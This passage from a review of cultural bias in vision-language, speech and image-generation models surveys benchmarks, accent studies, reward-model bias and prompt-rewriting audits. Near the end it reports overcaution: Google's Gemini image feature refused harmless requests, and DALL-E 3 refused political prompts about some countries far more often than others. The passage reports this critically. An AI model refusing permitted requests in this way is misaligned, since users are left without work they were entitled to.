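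- **Resolving a conflict between cues badly.** Someone at a birthday party in Indonesia photographs a wrapped present and asks in German whether to open it now. The model follows German custom and says yes, although the Indonesian custom is to wait.

Researchers have documented the first and third failures well, but mostly in models that are now old or small. There is less evidence on the second, and very little on conflicts between cultural cues. In one small study, speech models gave less helpful answers to people with certain accents. Researchers haven't established how much preference training contributes to any of these problems.

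### Recognising objects and rites

Researchers usually test recognition by showing a model a picture and asking a question about it. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) introduced CulturalVQA, a set of 2,378 questions about pictures from 11 countries. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports that GPT-4V answered between 43% and 72% of the questions correctly, depending on the country. Models did much better on North American cultures than on African and Islamic ones, and better on clothing and rituals than on food and drink.

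CVQA is larger, with 9,044 questions about 4,560 pictures from 28 countries, according to *CultureVLM* (2025). Local people chose the pictures and wrote each question in both their own language and English. Models did worse in the local languages, even on questions about local culture, so a model may recognise a local dish when asked in English but not when asked in the local language.

On a third test, ALM-bench, a model's scores can vary widely between languages. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports scores for small open models in 39 languages. Llama 3.2 11B scored 78.5% in English and Italian, but 28.8% in Igbo and 17.4% in Amharic.

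Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the scores are better evidence of which cultures and languages are hard than of how well the best models do now. Recent models' scores still vary widely on *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture. Grok 4.20 averaged 29.0 on the main measure, while another model reached 64.2.

Models can do well on non-Western material. In *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026), Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL recognised Chinese World Heritage Sites from single pictures 95% of the time, compared with 76% for people. But these sites are famous, and the web has many captioned photographs of them. On the hardest of the test's seven question types, the model scored only 64%.

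A model may also know a fact in words but fail to connect it to a picture. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested everyday cultural knowledge with written and pictured versions of the same questions. Pictures often helped, but models were inconsistent between the two versions, particularly for regions with less data. A model that scores well on a text-only test such as BLEnD may therefore still fail to recognise, for example, a region's typical breakfast in a picture.

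### What people see in the same picture

Two people can recognise everything in a picture and still describe it differently. Psychologists have found that Westerners tend to concentrate on the central figure, while East Asians pay more attention to the surroundings. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined whether models' descriptions in English and Japanese differ in the same way, and found that both output language and model size affected the style. A model's failure to match a user's style is hard to measure, because a description can be accurate in every detail and still omit what the user cares about.

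*VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,410 pairs of artworks and expert critiques from eight cultural traditions. In pilot tests, models had more difficulty interpreting a work's cultural meaning than describing its appearance or technique.

*See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares how well models match Western and East Asian viewers on three tasks: naming everyday objects, answering questions about pictures, and choosing the emotion that a painting evokes. The paper divides each model's score on the Western part of a task by its score on the East Asian part, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance and a ratio of 2 means the model scored twice as high on the Western part.

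Nearly all of the six existing models tested did better on the Western part of every task, though these models are now obsolete. Part of the gap in question answering may come from the questions, because the American and Chinese ones came from different datasets. The painting task avoids this problem because English and Chinese speakers labelled the same works.

To find a cause, the researchers attached the same vision encoder to two language models of the same size, each pretrained on two trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 2 was pretrained mostly on English text, and Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. The researchers then trained both models on the same pictures, with captions in English or Chinese. The table shows the ratios for paintings. The last column covers only paintings to which one group of speakers assigned a positive emotion and the other a negative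 one.

| Language model | Language of captions and prompt | All paintings | Paintings with opposite emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | 2.20 | 3.45 |
| Llama 2 | Chinese | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | English | 1.98 | 2.71 |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | 1.16 | 1.23 |

More Chinese text in pretraining made the models interpret paintings in a less Western way, even with English prompts. Using Chinese for the captions and prompt also helped, but much more with Baichuan 2 than with Llama 2. The pattern was similar for factual questions in Chinese, where the ratio was 1.50 with Llama 2 and 1.17 with Baichuan 2. Surprisingly, the text used to train the language model affected how well the combined model answered questions about photographs.

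Ananthram and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the goal, which makes sense for naming a toothbrush but less so for emotions. If English speakers find a painting frightening and Chinese speakers find it peaceful, one answer can't match both. A model that aimed to reflect the asker's view would score below 1 when prompted in Chinese. The best combination scored 1.23, so it still matched English speakers better.

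### Gestures and social norms

In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify where a gesture is offensive. They collected judgments on 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries, with about five raters per pair. They then had eight vision-language models classify from a picture how offensive each gesture would be in the country named in the prompt.

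GPT-4o, the best known of the eight models, correctly identified 87% of the offensive gestures but only 42% of the harmless ones. Its average was about 65%, compared with 50% for random answers, so much of its apparent sensitivity came from calling most gestures offensive. Describing the scene increased this tendency in the models that already had it.

The researchers also asked practical questions about ten gestures with a harmless or positive meaning in the United States, such as "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" GPT-4o answered wrongly in 83% of cases, usually by approving a gesture that could offend. It had been too suspicious when asked about offensiveness, but was too permissive when the question suggested a friendly purpose. The two tests cover different sets of gestures, but text-only tests show a similar contrast between direct and indirect questions.

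Two small models had error rates of only 13% and 16% on the practical questions. These low rates may not reflect cultural knowledge, because the test counts only approval of an offensive gesture as an error, so a model that always answered no would score perfectly.

The human labels are also rough. Raters came from the same region as the country being assessed, such as South-East Asia, but not always from the country itself. The researchers counted a gesture as offensive if at least three raters said so, or if a single rater called it hateful. This rule suits a developer who wants to avoid any risk of offence, but it could teach a model to warn people about gestures that most locals use without concern.

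Gestures in real life are part of an exchange, which a still picture can't capture. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed a social norm for each clip and judged whether the characters followed or broke it. Three people from the relevant culture then corrected its work, changing 18–26% of the entries for each American show and 42–53% for each Chinese one. A developer who relied on the model's labels alone would therefore have had much worse data on Chinese norms.

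The researchers tried seven open models on the final test, which has 542 items. When characters followed a norm, the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones, roughly the difference between 70% and 60% correct. The researchers found no such gap when characters broke a norm, though there were few Chinese examples of this. They also retested InternVL3.5, the best model on the American clips, with parts of the input removed. The scores run from 0 to 100 and weight followed and broken norms equally.

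| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Video and transcript | 71.5 | 56.4 |

With video alone, this model did slightly better on the Chinese clips. It did worse on them only when it had the transcript, so the cause may be poor transcription or the model's weaker Chinese rather than an inability to interpret Chinese manners. Varimalla and colleagues suggest that transcription quality or a greater reliance on non-verbal signals in Chinese communication could explain the result.

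Characters follow the norm in 64% of the American items and 83% of the Chinese ones, so a baseline that always answered "follows" would score about 39 on the American clips and 45 on the Chinese ones. LLaVA-NeXT-Video got almost exactly these scores, so it had probably learned nothing useful about either culture, despite its higher score on the Chinese clips.

### When the picture and the words disagree

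In the birthday present example, the picture shows where the party is, while the language suggests where the user comes from. Opening presents is a matter of local manners, so the location should usually count for more. But the guests might all be German, in which case it would be better to ask. A model that always followed one kind of cue would get some of these cases wrong.

In *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) studied how models combine a picture with a stated nationality. They asked five open models to write stories on 35 themes, such as honesty, for children of 42 nationalities. Each prompt included a picture, and the models produced 73,500 stories in all.

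The vocabulary changed with the child's nationality, so stories for Indian children mentioned *dadi* (a grandmother) and Diwali, while stories for Nigerian children mentioned jollof rice. Two people and an AI judge gave scores out of 10 to a sample of 50 stories per model. The models averaged 6.5 to 8.9 for using the picture well, but only 2.2 to 4.4 for writing from an insider's perspective. These figures are rough because there were so few evaluators for stories about dozens of countries.

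The study doesn't show how models respond when the picture and the text suggest different countries. The paper describes the pictures as constant across nationalities, but the researchers chose a separate picture for each nationality and theme by searching for phrases such as "kindness for a Canadian kid". So the picture and the text usually suggested the same country, and the Nigerian details could have come from either.

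Ananthram and colleagues provide better evidence that language can outweigh a picture. They trained one version of their Baichuan 2 model on captions in both English and Chinese. On the paintings that divided English and Chinese speakers, it matched English speakers 5.5 times as well as Chinese speakers when prompted in English, but only about 1.2 times as well when prompted in Chinese. The paintings were the same, so the language of the prompt changed the model's answers. However, prompting the six existing models in Chinese reduced their Western lean in only half of the comparisons.

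*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which did not study culture, gave six models a picture and a written range that disagreed slightly about the same quantity. All six correctly relied more on the picture when it was the more reliable cue, but between 39% and 78% of answers repeated the midpoint of the written range. If models treat cultural cues the same way, they will often answer the German speaker according to German custom without using the photograph.

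Researchers could test this by adapting *Beyond Words* (2025), which gives a model either a country's name or a picture from the country before asking it questions from the World Values Survey. They could pair a picture from one country with the name or language of another to see which cue the model follows.

### Accent and dialect

Many older voice assistants transcribed speech and passed the text to a language model. The model received no information about accent, except through transcription errors. The text could still show dialect, because dialect includes words and grammar as well as pronunciation. Words and grammar alone can affect how a model judges a speaker. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that text-only models associated dialect speakers with traits such as carelessness.

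Newer speech models process sound directly, so accent, pitch and hesitation can influence the answer. People have long discriminated by accent. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) cites studies in which landlords told callers with non-standard accents that a property was unavailable, but offered other callers appointments. A speech model could disadvantage a speaker by misunderstanding the question, or by understanding it and still giving a worse answer.

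The evidence on accuracy is fairly reassuring. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models spoken multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean, with two or three accents in each language. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80–82% in American, British and Indian English, 63–67% in Chinese and 62–64% in Korean, so the language mattered far more than the accent. Reversing the order of the options also lowered its scores, by up to 7 points. However, a text-to-speech model generated all the voices, and its Indian English may be easier to understand than that of many real speakers.

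In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used 40 open-ended questions to test whether some speakers get more useful advice than others, which multiple-choice questions can't show. They used voice cloning to produce each question in six English accents, with a male and a female voice for each accent, and with and without hesitations. Three open speech models gave 2,880 answers. Two of the three transcribed every accent about equally well, so misheard words are unlikely to explain differences in those two models' answers.

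The results depended on how the researchers measured helpfulness. When an AI judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, accent made no significant difference overall. When the judge compared pairs of answers, answers to Eastern European speakers lost 192 comparisons and won 142. Eighteen people then picked the best and worst answers from sets of four without knowing who had asked. They rated the answers to Eastern European and Chinese speakers significantly lower than those to Americans. Under the fitted model, people would prefer the answer to an American speaker over the answer to an Eastern European speaker about 64% of the time.

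The worse answers tended to be shorter and vaguer, but were seldom rude. This makes the problem hard for users to notice, because they can't see the better answers other speakers got. Women with Eastern European accents fared worst, at 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for women with southern British accents.

People rated the answers to Indian English speakers highest of all, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for Western speakers. Accent may not even be the cause, because each accent was based on only two people's voices, and something else about those voices, or a flaw in the cloning, could have caused the difference. The models also named only 19% of accents correctly, against 17% for guessing. A model could still respond to an accent it can't name, but confirming this would take an experiment with many more speakers.

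Research on gender suggests that speech models could stereotype speakers more as they get better at recognising accents. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) played eight speech models matched recordings of men and women saying the same words, then asked the models to choose between descriptions such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". Models that were better at detecting a speaker's gender made more stereotyped choices.

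Voices also had a stronger effect than written names in nearly all the models. For professions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an odds ratio of about 1.3 when it read a gendered name and 1.9 when it heard a voice, where 1 means no stereotyping. It is harder for a user to hide her accent when speaking than to leave her name out of a message. The recordings had only British and American accents, so the study doesn't show whether accents have the same effect. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) found mostly similar bias scores for American and British voices, but both accents carry high status, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal much discrimination.

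### How much preference training explains

None of these studies tests the same model on pictures or voices from several cultures before and after preference training, so they can't show that this training causes the failures. The most obvious other explanation is the data from which models first learn to connect images with text.

That explanation best fits recognition failures. A model trained on very few captioned pictures of youtiao will have trouble naming it, whatever raters prefer, because preference training rarely supplies missing knowledge. Ananthram and colleagues also cite earlier work that traced errors in identifying objects to the mix of training pictures.

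Their own experiment points to an even earlier stage, the text used to pretrain the language model. But it doesn't fully isolate pretraining, because they used the chat versions of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, which their makers had trained further. Llama 2 Chat agrees with American survey answers more than the pretrained version does, so some of its Western reading of paintings could have come from that later training.

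The experiment also does not rule out that image-text data could help. Adding Chinese captions did not consistently change results on factual questions, but the captions were machine translations of the English ones and described the same pictures. A Chinese caption for an American photograph adds little knowledge of China. Pictures from China, captioned by people there, might have had a larger effect.

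Ananthram and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix Western bias in the final stages of building a vision-language model. Later training can still reduce the errors. CulturalPangea, a version of the open model Pangea trained further on cultural questions about pictures, averaged 63.5% across the non-English languages in ALM-bench, up from Pangea's 59.9%. In Amharic, the score rose from 25.7% to 31.3%, still 45 points below CulturalPangea's English score.

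Preference training is a more plausible cause of the other failures. Raters who care mainly about the central figure would reward descriptions that concentrate on it, and those who find crossed fingers friendly would see nothing wrong with recommending the gesture. A model that has learned to judge answers from their wording alone may rely even more on the language of a question when the picture suggests another country. A developer could test these hypotheses by changing the raters or the comparisons.

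Comparisons of written answers may be a poor guide to what people want from spoken ones. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), some raters read pairs of answers and others heard them. The two groups preferred the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Two groups of readers might also disagree often, so the format may not explain all of the disagreement. But a developer who trains a voice assistant on readers' choices can't assume that listeners would choose the same answers, whatever their culture.

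Better data would help settle the question. RLHF-V and MM-RLHF were not designed to compare raters from different cultures, and CARE's raters judged only written answers. Guo and colleagues told CARE's raters to reward useful detail and to score any answer with wrong information below 6 out of 10. If raters followed the same instructions for photographs, an answer that called a youtiao a churro would score below 6, but each rater would still have to decide whether a seating plan counts as useful detail.

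## Cultural judgments in image generation

An image generator asked for a family dinner has to show particular faces, clothes, food and furniture even if the user mentions none of them, while a written answer can leave these details out. Human preferences can influence these details at four points: when developers filter the training pictures, when they train a reward model to score pictures, when they tune the generator to score well, and when a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the generator.

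The strongest causal evidence is about prompt rewriting, which adds national clichés to pictures. Scoring models also favour some people and styles, but most audits measure race and gender, which are poor substitutes for culture.

### From training pictures to finished images

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that rates pictures on a scale from 1 to 10 to estimate how much people would like them. LAION, a non-profit, used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion pictures from a larger collection, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of the Stable Diffusion generator on them. Developers now disclose less about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many current generators were trained on data filtered with the predictor.

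Image reward models work much like those for text. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers built three of them. For PickScore, anonymous users of a web app typed prompts and chose the picture they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated each picture's fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, then ranked the pictures overall. For HPS, annotators also ranked pictures, but image quality took precedence over the match to the prompt.

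Developers use these scores to pick the best of several pictures, compare generators and tune them. *HPSv3* (2025), for example, reports that reinforcement learning with each of four reward models made a generator's pictures more attractive. As with text, a single score hides any disagreement about what is attractive.

### What the scoring models favour

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality, and these included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Nothing from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections reached the threshold. The researchers call this an "imperial gaze".

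Much of the pattern may come from the predictor giving higher scores to flat, realistic pictures. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of all. A larger share of the Islamic collection than of the European sculpture and decorative arts scored at least 6. Such a filter still disadvantages cultures known mainly for their objects, but it disadvantages European objects too. Scores also varied widely among Western paintings. In a second collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, passed the threshold, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

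The ratings behind the predictor came from a narrow group. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, and most of the rest from a project in which 50 AI enthusiasts supplied 87% of the ratings. LAION's founder weighted the datasets according to his own taste.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used scoring models to optimise generated pictures. They adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts to raise each picture's score, and left the generator itself unchanged. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", didn't mention race. Of the pictures that had initially shown non-White people, a classifier labelled 89% as White after optimisation with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP's result suggests that preference ratings aren't the only cause of this shift, though they may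 well add to it.

Lowering the scores instead of raising them mostly left non-White people non-White, which suggests that the scoring models set the direction of the change. Otherwise, the pictures could have been drifting back to the generator's default, since the researchers had to search for starting noise that produced non-White doctors. PickScore had a different fault, raising the share of pictures flagged as "not safe for work" by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

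Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, found a different pattern after lightening and darkening the skin in photographs of 210 real faces. The LAION predictor and PickScore tended to prefer the unaltered photograph to either edited version, so they were mainly penalising the editing. The LAION predictor had appeared to strongly prefer darker skin on AI-generated faces, which shows that tests on generated faces can be misleading. HPSv2 and ImageReward didn't share the preference for unaltered photographs, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Skin tone is also only one of the features people use to judge race, and Xu doesn't claim to refute Abdel Magid and colleagues.

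The instructions given to raters may also matter. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several preference models give higher scores to attractive faces. ImageReward, whose instructions emphasized personal taste the least, was the least affected. Yet ImageReward also turned most non-White people White in the other experiment, so instructions that limit one bias can leave another in place. A preference model may even penalize an image for following the prompt. *Position* (2025), which argues against a universal standard of beauty for image models, found that HPSv3 gave lower scores to deliberately blurred or grainy photographs when the prompt asked for that style.

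*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias from human raters' choices to the output of a video generator. Two preference datasets, including the one behind PickScore, favoured pictures of White people. Reward models trained on these datasets exaggerated the imbalance, and a video generator tuned with the reward models picked up their biases. Tuning also made people's race and gender more consistent from frame to frame, so the stereotyped portrayals looked smoother. Because the researchers compared the generator before and after tuning, the study is better evidence about preference training than an audit of a finished model. But it covers broad ethnic groups and gender, and doesn't test whether a generator can show different cultural settings, rather than placing people of every ethnicity in an American kitchen.

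### Who finds a picture harmful

Developers also need people to judge which pictures are harmful. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity for the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). Between 20 and 30 raters judged each of 1,000 pictures, together with the prompt that produced it, for sexual content, violence or bias.

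Women gave higher harm scores than men 55% of the time, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gaps shrank when raters judged how harmful other people would find a picture. Small differences can change a verdict when a company uses only a few raters. Of the 450 bias examples, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of raters from outside that group would probably have passed. Raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers also missed many of the bias examples that the diverse raters considered harmful.

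The researchers favoured pictures that earlier raters had disagreed about, so disagreement is probably lower on ordinary pictures. DIVE also provides little evidence about differences between countries, because every rater lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English. Its ethnic categories are broad and count Middle Eastern raters as East Asian. A panel drawn from these 30 groups could still miss what people in Cairo or Jakarta would find offensive.

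### How systems rewrite prompts

Many commercial systems use a language model to expand or translate a user's prompt before generating an image. Users usually can't turn this step off and may not know about it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audited this step with a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW.

The researchers wrote 280 short prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work, religion and celebrations. Each prompt appears once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place. For example, "a living room" becomes "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. That makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers sent them to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and to Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in March and April 2026. They collected the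 pictures and the rewritten prompts.

DALL-E 3's prompt rewriter turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into someone running beside the Nile in Cairo with the pyramids in the background. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt about an Australian opposition politician.

The first of the study's two main scores, markedness, measures how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt:

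markedness = 1 − similarity(rewrite with no place, rewrite with the place)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between numerical representations of the two texts. Markedness was lowest for the United States (0.21 to 0.31, depending on the system), followed by the United Kingdom. It was highest for Finland (up to 0.47), followed closely by places in the Middle East and North Africa. Some of this gap may come from translation, since the researchers compared prompts in many languages with an English baseline. But prompts in German about Germany had the third-lowest markedness, so language can't explain the whole ranking.

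High markedness can be appropriate, because a living room in Morocco should differ from one in Ohio. The second score, flattening, therefore measures whether the rewriter uses the same few words for a place regardless of the subject. It averages the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive of that place and the share of prompts that receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Shares of 20% and 90%, for example, would give a score of 0.55.

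Swiss and Nordic places had the highest flattening scores. At least one of their ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. The flattening results don't divide neatly between the West and everywhere else, although the paper's summary stresses non-Western places.

The researchers then read the distinctive words and judged many of them stereotypical. Egypt's included "pyramid" and "sphinx", Mexico's "sombrero" and "mariachi", and Saudi Arabia's "desert" and "thobe". The lists alone are weak evidence of stereotyping, because any list of words that set a country apart will tend to include familiar national symbols. The stronger evidence is that such words appear in prompts on unrelated subjects.

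The audit also found that DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China and 50% of those in Russian about Russia, but fewer than 17% of those about the English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none, and GPT-Image refused fewer than DALL-E 3, with its refusals more evenly spread.

### Why the comparison supports a causal claim

When a cliché appears in both the rewritten prompt and the picture, the rewriting may have put it in the picture, or the generator may have learned from its training pictures to draw pyramids whenever a prompt mentions Egypt. To separate the two explanations, Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image's original and rewritten prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to Flux 2 and SDXL Lightning, two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. They kept every other setting the same.

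The researchers changed only the text of each prompt, and each generator's biases affect both versions. A consistent difference between the two sets of pictures therefore comes from the rewriting. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the table shows how often its descriptions included certain words.

| Country | Generator | Word | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
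| United Kingdom | Flux 2 | Union (Jack) | 12% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | SDXL | (double-)decker | 1% | 13% |
| Australia | Flux 2 | desert | 0% | 14% |
| India | Flux 2 | kurta | 8% | 17% |
| United States | Flux 2 | suburban | 2% | 13% |

India was a partial exception. Images generated from the original prompts also showed bindis and dhotis, and rewriting the prompts did not significantly increase markedness with SDXL.

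The main test covered only places where the prompts were in English, so it didn't include Egypt or Mexico. In a smaller test on Switzerland, which separated the effect of translation from that of rewriting, rewriting added fondue and lederhosen, though lederhosen are Bavarian and Austrian. The researchers chose the rewriter, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, so the size of the effect may differ in products that use another model. They compared rewriting only with no rewriting, so they didn't test whether a rewriter could add detail without adding clichés.

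Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, found a related problem in image generators that use a language model to interpret prompts. Removing the developers' standing instructions to that model weakened the link between neutral job titles and gender in its internal representation of the prompt. Their alternative, FairPro, has the model write new instructions for each prompt, which keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. FairPro reduced demographic bias, and the images matched their prompts almost as well on a standard test.

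Neither study shows where the language models learned these associations. Raters who like vivid detail might have rewarded a pyramid in the background, but the models could also have learned the association from web text about Egypt, which often mentions pyramids.

### Google's overcorrection in 2024

Rewriting prompts can also make pictures more diverse. In the WORLDVIEW audit, DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a White father and children of three other ethnicities. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, found that rewritten prompts produced more varied pictures, which sometimes departed from what the user had meant.

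Google had already run into this kind of problem in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot began to generate pictures of people. Users were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to depict white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google suspended the feature within weeks, after critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

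In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the feature's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

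Google first stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Raghavan promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. He didn't say whether the tuning had altered the generator, the prompts or both, so the episode can't be attributed to preference training.

The tuning was meant to stop one group from becoming the default, but it misrepresented history, and the refusals left some users without a picture. Two standards of fairness conflicted, since showing a varied group of people avoids stereotyping football players but misrepresents the German army in 1943. FairPro varies only what the user leaves open, but this wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem, because someone who asks for a German soldier from 1943 has not mentioned race. The system has to infer what the period implies without relying on stereotypes, such as always placing people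 who exercise in Egypt in front of the pyramids.
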